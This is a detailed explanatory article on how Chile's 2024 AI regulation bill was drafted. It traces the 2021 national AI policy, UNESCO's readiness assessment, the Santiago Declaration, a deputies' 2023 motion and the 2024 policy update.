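# How Chile's 2024 AI regulation bill (Boletín 16821-19) came to be drafted

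## The starting point: presidential bills in Chile and the 2021 AI policy

On 7 May 2024 President Gabriel Boric of Chile sent a bill to regulate artificial intelligence to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill's file number, or Boletín, is 16821-19. The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (the Science Ministry, or Ministerio de Ciencia) had led the work under its minister, Aisén Etcheverry. In the statement of reasons that opens the bill, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), Boric said he wanted a legal framework for the different uses of AI that would promote innovation and protect people's fundamental rights.

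The main dates on the way there:

- First half of 2019: the Science Ministry compares other countries' AI strategies, and President Sebastián Piñera orders one for Chile.
- September 2019: the ministry convenes twelve experts, and a Senate committee delivers a diagnosis of its own.
- 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021: the ministry opens a draft to public comment.
- 20 September 2021: Piñera signs the decree approving Chile's first National AI Policy (the 2021 policy).
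- November 2021: UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issues its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
- 2023: Etcheverry, a month into office, calls the experts of 2021 back together, as Mediabanco reported. A committee of the Chamber works on an AI bill that deputies had proposed themselves (the 2023 motion).
- June to September 2023: more than 300 people take part in a UNESCO study of how ready Chile is to apply the Recommendation, which appears in October as UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023).
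- October 2023: twenty countries sign the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023).
- January to March 2024: 640 people answer an online consultation on a revised policy, by the count in the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024).
- 11 April 2024: date of the decree approving the revision (the 2024 update). The official gazette carried it only on 28 January 2025, as the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025).
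- 7 May 2024: Boric sends the bill to the Chamber.

### Who may propose what

In Chile, a bill from the President is called a Message (*mensaje*) and a bill from senators or deputies is called a Motion (*moción*), according to *Formación de la ley*, a public explainer by the Cámara de Diputadas y Diputados. Either kind can start in the Chamber or the Senate, depending on its subject.

Staff in the ministry responsible for the subject draft a Message. The Ministry General Secretariat of the Presidency (SEGPRES) coordinates the text with the rest of the government and manages its passage through Congress, and the President signs it. Article 33 of the Constitution, in the version that the Cámara de Diputadas y Diputados publishes, lets the President entrust a minister with coordinating the other ministries and with the government's relations with Congress. The AI bill followed this pattern.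 The Science Ministry led the work, and the document reached the Chamber under SEGPRES letterhead.

The two kinds of bill differ more in what they may contain than in how they pass through Congress. Article 65 of the Constitution reserves certain subjects to the President, a privilege that Chilean lawyers call exclusive initiative. These subjects include taxes, state finances, the country's political and administrative division, the creation of public services and paid public posts, and the functions of those services. Jordan (2024), in *Agenda legislativa y elementos de la tramitacion de proyectos de ley*, reads the article as giving the President the lead in legislating on the main subjects. The consultancy Nexos (2025) says that in practice the rule covers anything that involves public spending, and that it applies to amendments as well as bills. A Motion on a reserved subject is inadmissible,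 as the think tank Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2020) explains.

For a law on AI, the words about what public services do matter most. A deputy can propose to ban a practice, or to require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine. But a deputy cannot propose creating an agency to inspect and fine those companies, or giving the job to an existing one. So a general AI law with an enforcer had to come from the President or pick up presidential amendments along the way. The President can also speed up discussion of a bill by attaching an "urgency" to it.

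The bill Boric sent uses risk-based regulation, in which the rules grow stricter with the harm a use of AI could cause, up to prohibition. The rules apply to uses of AI rather than to the software itself, so a face-matching program could be harmless when used to unlock its owner's phone and unacceptable when used to monitor a crowd. In the Message, the government distinguished four levels (unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk) and acknowledged the bill's resemblance to the European Union's AI Act.

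### How the ministry made the 2021 policy

The 2021 policy had no such scheme and dealt mostly with how Chile could get more out of the technology. The official gazette printed its full text, with an account of how it came about, as the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). In the first half of 2019, officials from the Science Ministry, the Economy Ministry and SEGPRES compared the AI strategies that governments had published so far, most of them in the northern hemisphere. They also found more than 30 AI projects that Chilean public services were designing, introducing or already running. The Science Ministry took this preliminary analysis to Piñera, who ordered a national policy and an action plan.

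The Senate was also pressing for an AI strategy. In September 2019 its committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation gave Piñera and his science minister a document on the "urgency" of developing one. That month the ministry was assembling a committee of twelve experts to help with the base text, and two academics who had led the writing of the Senate document joined the expert committee.

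The list in the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), its own edition of the policy, suggests that the twelve advisers came largely from universities, and many from computing and engineering. The exceptions included the law professor Alberto Cerda; the economist Raphael Bergoeing, who chaired the National Productivity Commission; María Pérez, a data science lead at Airbnb; and Aisén Etcheverry, who held a master's degree in law and was then running the National Research and Development Agency, the state's research funder. Etcheverry was later the minister behind the 2024 bill, under a president of the opposite political camp.

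The ministry planned to launch the policy in April 2020, but social unrest and then COVID-19 delayed it, according to the entry in the OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025). The delay left time for much broader participation. The ministry published a provisional table of contents and invited anyone to contribute. It ran 69 discussion groups across the regions and held 15 webinars on AI from the viewpoint of different disciplines. Interested people organised another 70 discussion groups themselves.

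The sources disagree on how many people took part. The body of the Ministerio de Ciencia decree lists 1,300 people who answered the open call, 400 in the regional groups and 5,300 at the webinars. These add up to 7,000, and the ministry's report on the later consultation also gives "more than 7,000". But the decree's opening recitals put the number above 8,000, as does the ministry's launch announcement, which Radio Antillanca carried. The webinar count probably explains the difference. The ministry's own edition of the policy gives 5,300 webinar participants in the summary and 6,600 a few pages later, and the larger figure brings the total to 8,300. On either count, at least three quarters of the participants were in the webinar audience. Perhaps 1,700 people, those in the open call and the regional groups, did something closer to deliberating.

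The second stage was a consultation on the finished draft. Detailed comments came from 209 people and organisations, including the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, which had taken part throughout. Its paper, *Consideraciones criticas sobre el borrador de la Politica Nacional de IA*, congratulated the ministry on opening the text to the public but, as its title suggests, was written to criticise the draft.

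In June 2021 a committee of ministers agreed to submit the policy to the President and to oversee how it was carried out. Piñera and his science minister, Andrés Couve, signed the decree on 20 September. Couve presented the policy in late October at an observatory in Santiago, where Etcheverry was among the guests. The gazette published the decree on 3 December.

### What the policy promised, and whom it could bind

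The policy runs for ten years, to 2031, and has three parts, called axes. The first, enabling factors, covers the trained people, infrastructure and data a country needs to have AI at all. The second, development and adoption, covers research, business and the state's own use of AI. The third covers ethics, legal and regulatory aspects, and socioeconomic impacts. The policy describes this axis as probably the most mixed of the three, with topics ranging from consumer protection and intellectual property to cyberdefence and the share of women in the field.

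An action plan turned this into 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, with public investment of 26 billion pesos, roughly 30 million US dollars at the time. The examples that the ministry chose for its launch announcement include doctoral scholarships in AI, certificates for AI skills, incentives for technology companies to hire people with doctorates, and a faster roll-out of 5G networks, and none of them restricts what anyone may do with AI.

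The 2021 AI policy was cautious about legislation. It described Latin American countries, including Chile, as particularly late in debating and making rules for AI, which it said left researchers and companies uncertain. To build regulatory certainty, it proposed starting with a review of existing rules on fundamental rights to find which ones needed repeal or updating. It supported bills already in Congress, especially those on personal data and computer crime, and anticipated possible new bills on labour law. It did not plan a general AI law. It referred to the "rigidity" of regulating by statute and preferred an agile public body that would use guides to good practice, incentives and voluntary commitments from companies. It called for a flexible framework and an ecosystem that was "not over-regulated".

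Two ideas in the 2021 AI policy anticipated the bill. The policy proposed exploring regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which firms can test a system before release, and the government took these up in 2024. It also proposed matching checks for gender discrimination to how critical an application was. This was a risk-based approach, but it applied only to that problem, and private firms would receive only recommendations.

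The bill's Message also shares wording with the 2021 policy. In it, the government called it indispensable to provide regulatory certainty that allows AI research, development and implementation while respecting fundamental rights. This slightly expands the policy's main objective on regulation, and the expanded version appears in the 2024 update in almost the same words. The Message also includes a lightly edited passage from the policy on speeding up the country's adaptation to technological change. The drafters plainly worked from these texts. But the borrowed sentences concern why Chile should regulate. On how to regulate, the bill followed Europe, although the 2021 policy had aimed for a Chilean path that need not be the one taken in the northern hemisphere.

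A decree could not have imposed strict duties on companies, even if the government had wanted them. Segpres' *¿Cómo se hacen las leyes en Chile?* (2025), a manual for citizens, explains the order of Chilean legal norms. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which command, forbid or permit and normally need the approval of Congress, and then by the general rules that the executive issues to complement and detail the laws. Piñera approved the policy under his constitutional power to issue decrees and rules of this lower rank, and in 2021 Chile had no AI law for them to detail. His decree could set ministries to work and guide their programmes, but it could not oblige a bank to test its credit-scoring system for bias or fine the bank for refusing. Companies still had to obey the general statutes on consumers and private data, but for anything specific to AI the state could only make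 recommendations.

Boric, a left-wing president who succeeded the conservative Piñera in March 2022, kept the policy. The Ministerio de Ciencia's 2024 update describes it as a *política de Estado*, a policy meant to outlast the government that made it, and keeps its horizon of 2031. Eight of the original twelve experts sat on the committee for the revision. Boric affirmed in the Message that the policy remained in force, and said its part on governance and ethics was being revised because AI had advanced so quickly since 2021.

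## The 2023 diagnosis: expert meetings, UNESCO's assessment and the Santiago Declaration

About a month after Aisén Etcheverry became science minister in 2023, she reconvened the experts who had advised the ministry on the 2021 policy. She had been one of the twelve, and eight of the other eleven attended. In a statement carried by Mediabanco, the ministry said ChatGPT had prompted the meeting. Etcheverry said AI was moving so fast that the government had to reconsider what it wanted to do about such uses and their social consequences.

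She also invited new people, including Martín Tironi, who directed a research centre on the futures of AI, and Kathya Araujo, who studies social ties and imbalances of power. Their fields fit Etcheverry's remark that in less than three years the focus had moved from developing the technology to its social implications. The group discussed jobs, cybersecurity, technical education and how AI could blur people's sense of what is true. It also discussed whether to regulate through general principles or more specific laws.

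Etcheverry said there were ideas about regulating AI, but she did not announce a bill. She said Chile first had to be clear about what it was trying to regulate and look closely at the models of the European Union, the United States and China. In her view, each of them had written rules to suit the strategic position it wanted in AI, and Chile was starting to do the same.

Most of the people at the meeting stayed involved, and they include ten of the eleven experts whom the Ministerio de Ciencia credits in its edition of the 2024 update. According to *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation on the bill, the bill takes account of the advisers' recommendations for that update. It is hard to tell how much these recommendations affected the bill, because the ministry was also gathering advice on the same questions through a much larger exercise with UNESCO.

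### The UNESCO Recommendation and the Readiness Assessment

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is based on human rights, human dignity and environmental sustainability, and sets out principles such as transparency and accountability, along with policies for governments. It is not a treaty, and UNESCO cannot penalise governments that ignore it, but it calls for stricter regulation than Chile's 2021 policy. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who wrote the foreword to UNESCO's report on Chile, said the Recommendation rests on the belief that light-touch regulation "is insufficient".

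To find out whether a country can put the Recommendation into practice, UNESCO designed the Readiness Assessment. In Chile it had three stages.

The first was a questionnaire with five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural. The legal questions cover which laws exist and what they require. Much of the rest is statistics and international rankings. The answers for Chile include 15 data centres, research and development spending of 0.34% of GDP in 2020, and a wide gap between men and women among science and engineering graduates. Ministries supplied much of the information, and a steering committee of officials from several of them first met on 4 August 2023. Foresight Consulting (2024), the firm that ran the exercise with the ministry, later recalled that busy officials gave little information when approached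 individually but were eager to describe their work on AI in a group, as long as nobody called the exercise an evaluation.

The second stage was a public consultation. In June and July 2023 the ministry and UNESCO held six sessions, each on one theme and in a different region.

| Theme | Region | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Antofagasta | 33 | 21 |
| Democracy | Valparaíso | 37 | – |
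| Government | Santiago | 38 | – |
| Health, education and security | Biobío | 32 | – |
| Regulation | Araucanía | 28 | 7 |
| Environment | Magallanes | 35 | 5 |

The people in the rooms add up to 203. More than 100 experts joined virtual discussions held in parallel, which gives the "more than 300" that the government has quoted ever since. (In the Message, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia counts seven discussion tables, perhaps because it includes the virtual ones.)

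The sessions used a technique called backcasting. Participants imagined several good and bad ways AI might develop in Chile by 2050, then worked backwards to what the country would have to do now to reach the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. The consultants analysed the results both by hand and with language-processing software, and sorted them into opportunities and challenges.

In the third stage Foresight's team wrote the country report, with twenty recommendations.

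### What participants said about regulation

The session on regulation, held in Araucanía in southern Chile, had the fewest attendees. Their clearest demand was for sandboxes and "regulatory prototypes", which let officials test a rule on a small scale before Congress makes it law. They reasoned that AI changes quickly and is hard to define, so a legislature that doesn't test its rules will probably write the wrong ones or write them too late.

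Participants also worried about who would be responsible when a system fails, and about how to reconcile transparency with privacy and cybersecurity. They wanted robust privacy rules for technologies such as image recognition. But much of the session was about using AI to make and enforce law, including widening public participation in legislation, spotting companies that break the rules and simplifying regulation. Participants feared that the same tools could be used to manipulate public opinion or give a false impression of what citizens want. These points do not amount to a call for a general AI law with levels of risk.

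Some of the more specific requests came from other regions. In Valparaíso, people discussing democracy also asked for sandboxes, and for alternatives to strict regulation that would still protect citizens from bias and misuse of their data. In Biobío, participants feared not knowing whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, especially in health care, and asked for clear rules about it. They also proposed controlled spaces for experiments, without using the word "sandbox".

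The firm Foresight cautioned that participants in such sessions are usually self-selected and may not represent society as a whole. The sessions are therefore decent evidence of what interested Chileans were worried about in mid-2023, but a weak guide to what the public wanted from a law.

### The gaps in Chilean law

The legal part of the diagnosis is more solid, because anyone can check it against the statutes.

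Its main finding concerned personal data. Chile's data protection act dated from 1999, and Congress had approved only four of sixty proposed amendments. The act's rules on consent predated modern digital services, it allowed too many exceptions for sensitive data, and its penalties were too low. It did not require organisations to limit themselves to the data they needed. No single authority enforced it. The Council for Transparency, a public body, oversaw the state's compliance, and several other organisations shared responsibility for the rest. A bill to replace the act and create a Data Protection Agency was in its last stages in Congress.

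No law covered how the state bought AI. In December 2022 the public purchasing agency, ChileCompra, had issued standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects. The terms addressed risks such as bias and misuse of personal data, but they were an administrative instrument and too new for anyone to have judged whether they worked.

Chilean law also did not require anyone to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system. Citizens who suspected it could request information from public bodies under the transparency law, but not from private companies. Chile had no rules on oversight of AI systems or on compensation for the damage they cause, though the motion that deputies had introduced in April 2023 proposed some.

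Experts told the consultants that the obstacles to AI policy included slow lawmaking, the outdated data law, tight budgets, ministries with different priorities, and a presidential term of only four years. They also reported large gaps in the public sector's knowledge of AI.

### The recommendations

Five of the twenty recommendations concern regulation, and the consultants put four of those five on a list of ten priorities.

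The first was to finish two bills already in Congress, the data protection bill and a cybersecurity bill that would create a dedicated agency. The consultants wanted the government to give both "maximum urgency" because they saw the bills as the legal foundation for governing AI.

Next they recommended a specialised body to monitor AI policy and the use of AI under existing law, and to propose better rules. They said that while setting it up, the government should discuss with Congress and the public why an AI bill mattered and what it should contain. That discussion should draw on a study of how the European Union, the United States, China and other advanced countries were regulating AI. Etcheverry had already named the EU, US and Chinese models at her meeting with the experts, so this recommendation repeated the ministry's own plan.

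The consultants also recommended sandboxes in logistics, health, environmental protection and the creative industries, with a target date of 2024. Regulators would relax some requirements during the tests but keep safeguards for users, and learn what the permanent rules should be. The report cites Colombia, Brazil and South Korea as examples. Chile's Economy Ministry had discussed in 2021 which sectors would suit AI sandboxes.

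The last two recommendations did not require a new law. One was to write ethical principles into public purchasing rules. The other, which was not on the priority list, was to use guidelines and presidential instructions, because changing laws takes so long. In December 2023 the Science Ministry and SEGPRES issued a circular on the responsible use of AI in the public sector.

For an eventual law, the consultants listed seven guiding elements:

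1. Transparency and explainability, especially where a system's decisions affect people's rights.
2. Ethical and legal impact assessments before use, particularly in fields such as health care and justice.
3. Clear oversight, with legal responsibility for harm or bias.
4. A ban on unacceptable uses, such as mass surveillance without proper consent.
5. Measures to ensure equity and prevent discrimination.
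6. Technical and ethical standards for companies and organisations.
7. An independent body to issue guidelines, audit assessments and ensure compliance.

The consultants added that drafters should consider the "various risk levels" of AI, but they did not propose risk categories or sort uses into them. A government could have followed all seven points and produced a law quite unlike the European one. Most documents on AI ethics contained similar points by 2023, so finding one of them in the bill does not prove that it came from this list.

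### How independent was the assessment?

The ministry was closely involved in the assessment published under UNESCO's name. It chose the six themes with UNESCO, coordinated the regional workshops and helped collect the information. Foresight described the ministry as a "strong champion" that wanted to update its AI policy, and the assessment as a complement to that work. The firm's lesson for other countries was that, because governments resist evaluation, it should be aligned with what they already want to do.

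One of the people who assessed Chile's AI policy had also run the process that produced it. UNESCO credits José Antonio Guridi among the members of Foresight's team who prepared the diagnosis and drafted the report. The Ministerio de Ciencia's consultation draft of the 2021 policy names him as its coordinator, and an OECD profile, *José Antonio Guridi*, describes him as "leading the creation" of the policy. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he advised the Science Ministry in 2019 and 2020, headed a technology unit at the Economy Ministry in 2021 and 2022, and then co-founded Foresight. The minister who welcomed the assessment had sat on the policy's expert committee.

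That was not improper, since Chile has few specialists in AI policy and someone who knew the 2021 process so well was an obvious choice. But the report's praise for the policy should carry less weight as a result. The consultants attribute the policy's survival under a new government partly to the broad participation in writing it, and Guridi had already made a similar argument in a conference paper with Julio Pertuzé, another member of Foresight's team. The same caution doesn't apply to the findings on the law, which are unflattering and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the 2021 policy. The 2021 policy had also suggested sandboxes, but people in three of the six sessions asked for them or something like them, so the idea did not come only from the consultants.

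The claim that Chile came first is a smaller problem. In the foreword, Ramos called Chile the "very first country to complete" the assessment and the report, while the summary two pages later calls it "one of the first countries in the world to implement" the method. Both can be true, since several countries may have started and Chile finished first. The government merged the two claims in the Message and in the ministry's edition of the 2024 update, which call Chile the first country in the world to *implement* the method. That is more than the report's summary supports.

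The Message also overstates how decisive the assessment was. Boric put the UNESCO Recommendation and the assessment first in the bill's background, and wrote that the results led to the AI policy update and to the need for regulatory initiatives. But according to Foresight, the ministry already wanted the update, and deputies had introduced their AI bill two months before the first session. The assessment contributed to both efforts but did not start them. It gave the government a written inventory of legal gaps and a recommendation, under UNESCO's name, to begin discussing an AI bill.

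### The Santiago Declaration

The report came out in October 2023, the same month Chile hosted a regional forum and ministerial summit on the ethics of AI. Chile's government convened the summit with UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Mediabanco reported that eighteen countries were present when the forum opened on 23 October. Twenty countries signed the resulting declaration. Radio Nuevo Mundo lists the signatories as Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* places the signing at La Moneda, the presidential palace.

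The *Declaración de Santiago* (Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, 2023) has a long preamble, eleven proclamations and a short list of decisions. In the preamble, the governments call states the "privileged" actors for setting rules on technology within an ethical framework. They complain that developing countries have been absent from, or poorly represented in, global decisions about AI. They want people in the region to take part in research and development, not only to supply raw data and manual annotation that adds little value.

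Two of the proclamations are relevant to legislation. In the first, the governments say they will take UNESCO's Recommendation into account in their national policies, as well as the tools that come from it, including the Readiness Assessment. In the second, they agree to "begin an analysis" of the need for new legal frameworks, seeking a balance between controlling risks through rules that apply before harm occurs and encouraging innovation in the region. The other proclamations cover education, inclusion, the effects on workers, investment, data and shared computing power.

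The decisions are mostly organisational. The governments set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region, elected Chile to lead it, and asked Chile to call a meeting in the first half of 2024.

None of this bound Chile to pass a law. The declaration is best read as a political statement with a work programme. It has no ratification procedure, no date of entry into force and no penalty for a government that does nothing. Even its commitment on legal frameworks is only to study whether they are needed, so a country could have kept it by concluding that they were not.

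The programme continued after the Santiago summit, which governments called a milestone in the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024). A third summit, held in Santo Domingo in June 2026, approved a roadmap for 2026 and 2027, after a first one for 2024 and 2025, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* that more than twenty countries also agreed at the summit to form a regional group of specialists on AI and disinformation.

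The Santiago Declaration's influence on Chile's bill is much harder to find. Boric never mentions it in the Message, although his government had hosted the summit barely six months earlier. The omission is odd because the Message surveys foreign and international work on AI, including the EU's AI Act, voluntary commitments by American companies, Chinese rules on algorithms and a United Nations paper from April 2024.

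The Santiago Declaration is linked to the bill through the 2024 update, which the Message names as part of the bill's background. The Ministerio de Ciencia describes the declaration in the update as a milestone that gives the region a common voice, and says it incorporated results from the summit into the update. The clearest example is in the part on international relations, where the ministry added the goal of promoting discussion of AI governance in Latin America and the Caribbean. This is a foreign policy goal and does not affect what a company or a public body in Chile may do with AI.

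Beyond that, the only evidence that the declaration influenced the bill is a plausible motive. Chile's government had just taken charge of the region's working group, so it had a reason to show progress at home. Many of the declaration's principles reappear in the bill, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination, but they could have come directly from UNESCO's Recommendation. The governments acknowledge in the declaration's footnotes that they took their list from the Recommendation, and Chile's ministry had been working with it for months before the signing in Santiago.

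## From consultation to Congress: the deputies' bill, the updated policy and the introduction of May 2024

Deputies had proposed an AI law a year before the government did. On 24 April 2023 eight of them filed a motion, Boletín 15869-19. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2023), a tracking sheet from a university medical faculty, lists them as the Christian Democrat Eric Aedo, the Radical Cosme Mellado, the Socialist Nelson Venegas, the Communist Marisela Santibáñez, Karen Medina and Rubén Darío Oyarzo of the populist Party of the People, and the independents Tomás Lagomarsino and Erika Olivera. Two days later the motion went to the Chamber's committee on the future, science and technology.

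The deputies were reacting to recent news. A Kuwaiti outlet had just shown a newsreader generated by AI, a Colombian judge had used ChatGPT in a ruling, and Chilean prosecutors had announced a system to find patterns in criminal records. In *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023) called the 2021 policy a great advance but objected that it stood outside the legal framework. They wanted state bodies to have powers of control, authorisation and inspection.

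### What the deputies proposed

The deputies said they had based their motion on the European Union's AI Act, which they described as a regulation adopted in 2021. The first draft dates from 2021, but the EU did not adopt the law until 2024, so the motion copied a text that was still changing.

The bill banned systems of "unacceptable risk", such as those that manipulate people subliminally, and social scoring by public authorities. It also banned remote biometric identification in public places, though police could use it with a court order to find missing children, stop an imminent threat or pursue a suspect. It listed eleven high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and border control, and added a general clause for anything equally dangerous.

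The motion went well beyond the European model in how it enforced these rules. The Science Ministry would create a National AI Commission, chaired by the minister, with unpaid members proposed by the science committees of both chambers and by the council of university rectors. Anyone who wanted to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile would first have to apply to the commission:

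1. The applicant submits technical documentation so that the commission can judge the system's risk.
2. The commission has 60 calendar days to approve the application, reject it or comment on it. After comments, the applicant has 30 days to reply and the commission another 30 to decide.
3. The commission refuses systems of unacceptable risk. High-risk systems must meet further conditions, including a risk management plan, event logs and a button for shutting the system down.
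4. An approved system gets a certificate for five years. A substantial change to the system requires a new application.

Unlike the European law, the motion required authorisation at every level of risk. It also defined a user as any person or organisation that uses an AI system, so under a literal reading, a student would have needed a government certificate to use ChatGPT. The deputies presumably did not intend this, since they also wrote that they did not want to raise the cost of AI disproportionately.

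The penalties were a fine of 200 UTM (the inflation-linked unit in which Chile sets fines), roughly 15,000 US dollars at the time, and prison for anyone who developed, distributed or used a system of unacceptable risk. The prison sentence was five years and a day to ten years (*presidio mayor* in its minimum degree).

### The hearings and the Senate's working group

The Chamber committee spent much of 2023 hearing experts on the motion. Etcheverry's slides for a talk on 31 May 2024, *Proyecto de ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), give a total of about 100 over eight months. *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a Catholic University analysis by Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), gives a total of more than 35 "actors" across 2023 and 2024. The smaller number covers the longer period, so the two sources cannot have counted the same thing. Perhaps the academics counted organisations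 and the ministry counted each of their representatives.

Some of the speakers were already advising the government. María Paz Hermosilla, who directs a public innovation laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, appeared on 16 October. Her slides, *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile* (Hermosilla, 2023), list her as a member of the ministry's expert committee on the AI policy. Others commented on the motion itself. On 27 September, the computer scientist Gonzalo Acuña took the committee through the text and suggested improvements, which he set out in *Proyecto en trámite sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (Acuña, 2023).

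Meanwhile, in a separate Senate exercise called "Legislating on AI", the committee on future challenges convened a technical working group that met from September to November 2023. The Message (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial*, 2024) puts the number of professionals at more than 120, from philosophers and journalists to database engineers. Etcheverry's slides give more than 100 in five sub-groups, while Álvarez and Mena's *Regulación de IA en Chile* (2024), a study from the Catholic University's innovation centre, gives more than 70 in six. Different rules for counting invitations and attendance could explain the discrepancy.

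The senators divided the discussion among six sub-groups. Four dealt with the future of AI, public policy, talent and industry, and algorithmic bias. The other two took their categories from the European law, with one discussing unacceptable and high risk and the other discussing limited risk and generative AI. The Senate's experts were therefore already working within the European risk levels in late 2023, and were not well placed to tell the government whether Chile should use those levels at all. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the group on the future of AI agreed on regulating fundamental principles, but also wanted to avoid over-regulation and conflicts with existing laws.

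The government said it had taken both chambers' work into account, in the bill and in the 2024 update. It did not say which provisions came from the hearings or the working group. Where the bill and the motion agree, for example on banning subliminal manipulation, both may simply have followed Europe.

### Why the government did not amend the motion

In the Message, Boric lists the committee's work on the motion as part of the bill's background and then presents a different text without giving a reason.

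Etcheverry came closest to an explanation when she described the bill in May 2024, in a ministry text published by Radio Nuevo Mundo as *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024). She said that technologies would not need certification or analysis before entering the market. Each company would classify its own systems against a list of risks and follow the rules for the relevant category. She did not mention the deputies' motion, which had proposed certification before market entry. The Message adds a general preference for broad, simple standards, with the details left to rules below statute level.

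The President's exclusive initiative is another possible explanation, since the motion would have given a commission under the Science Ministry new powers to license and suspend AI systems. The deputies may have made the commission's members unpaid to avoid the related limits on spending. The Chamber let the motion into committee, but the commission, its central institution, was still open to challenge. Boric's bill gave enforcement to the future Data Protection Agency and created a department for technology and AI in the Science Ministry, neither of which deputies could have proposed.

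But exclusive initiative explains why the government had to act, not why it didn't act through amendments. Boric could have added the agency and the department to the deputies' text, or replaced it entirely with a substitute amendment. His government was willing to use amendments. Amunátegui and colleagues record that the executive had amended the AI bill five times by December 2025.

The rest of the explanation is inference. The motion's articles on the commission, applications, certificates and the register all depended on prior authorisation, so a government that rejected authorisation would have had to rewrite most of the text. A new bill also carried the President's own statement of reasons and the sponsorship of eleven ministries, and it gave Etcheverry something to announce alongside the new AI policy. Of these reasons, the disagreement over authorisation is the best supported, because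 the minister described that choice.

By the end of 2023, five bills in Congress mentioned AI in their titles, including proposals on identity theft and on reading mammograms. Álvarez and Mena found that none had advanced by the first half of 2024.

### The December 2023 circular

The December 2023 circular gave public bodies guidance on adopting and using AI tools. The government also intended to use it to measure, at least roughly, how far AI had spread through the public sector and whether it was useful there.

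Like the policy decree of 2021, the circular put no duties on private companies. In the Message, the government names the circular as relevant background and describes it as a first attempt to learn how the state was using AI, which is probably its main link to the bill. When the ministry presented the updated policy in May 2024, it said that more than 100 public services were already using AI.

### What changed in the 2024 update

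The ministry kept the three axes of the 2021 policy and concentrated on the third, now called governance and ethics. It put a draft of that axis to online consultation from 15 January to 15 March 2024, as Semanario Local reported. Between 78.3% and 91.7% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the proposals, depending on the item. Respondents had chosen to answer the ministry's questionnaire about its own proposals, so the figures mostly show that the draft met no organised opposition.

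The revised axis has ten parts. According to the ministry's account in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024), five were new: international coordination, the environment and the climate crisis, inclusion and non-discrimination, children and adolescents, and culture and heritage. The other five cover regulation and institutions, gender equality, work, intellectual property, and digital security.

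On regulation the ministry had moved a long way from 2021, when it had warned about the rigidity of statutes. The first objective of the governance axis was now to promote a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for AI systems. In the decree, the Ministerio de Ciencia argued that generative AI had brought new social and ethical problems and needed "novel and different" regulation, made with the participation of everyone involved. Four actions followed:

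- update the laws that complement AI regulation, in line with international standards;
- add ethical and transparency requirements to public purchasing;
- agree on minimum requirements for responsible AI, such as accountability and data protection;
- encourage citizens to take part in making the rules.

The regulation part of the updated policy gave the government a mandate to regulate AI. It did not sort AI into risk levels, list banned uses or name an enforcer, so the design of the law had to come from elsewhere.

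The ethical principles, however, are nearly the same in both documents. Under the heading of responsible, people-centred AI, the update sets out seven guidelines, from human control and technical robustness to accountability. The bill has the same seven plus consumer protection, and some of the definitions match almost word for word. Both texts require AI to be a tool at the service of people that respects human dignity and personal autonomy. The ministry was preparing the two documents at the same time, so the match shows a shared draft or source but does not prove that the policy came first.

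The action plan was a separate document. In the decree, the ministry said only that it would prepare one. The plan it presented in May contained 177 actions for 14 ministries, with progress checks every six months. One hundred of the actions had a deadline of 2026, and the ministries had committed to finishing those within Boric's term. Examples in the announcement include teaching about AI from preschool, courses for small businesses, a survey of the country's computing infrastructure and ethical standards for publishing health data. Like the 2021 plan, the 2024 plan was mainly a programme of work for the state.

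### From the decree to the bill

The policy decree is dated 11 April 2024. Etcheverry presented the policy and the plan at La Moneda on Thursday 2 May, the date in UNESCO's news release (2024). *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026, Minister of Science* (2024), a copy of the announcement on the website of Marca Chile, the country's promotion agency, is dated 7 May and says the presentation took place "today". That must be the posting date, because UNESCO's release was already out on 4 May.

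The official gazette published the decree on 28 January 2025, more than nine months after its date and almost nine months after the bill reached Congress. The 2021 policy had been published there after about ten weeks. When deputies received the bill, the policy that the government cited as its background was public, but the latest version in the gazette was still the one from 2021.

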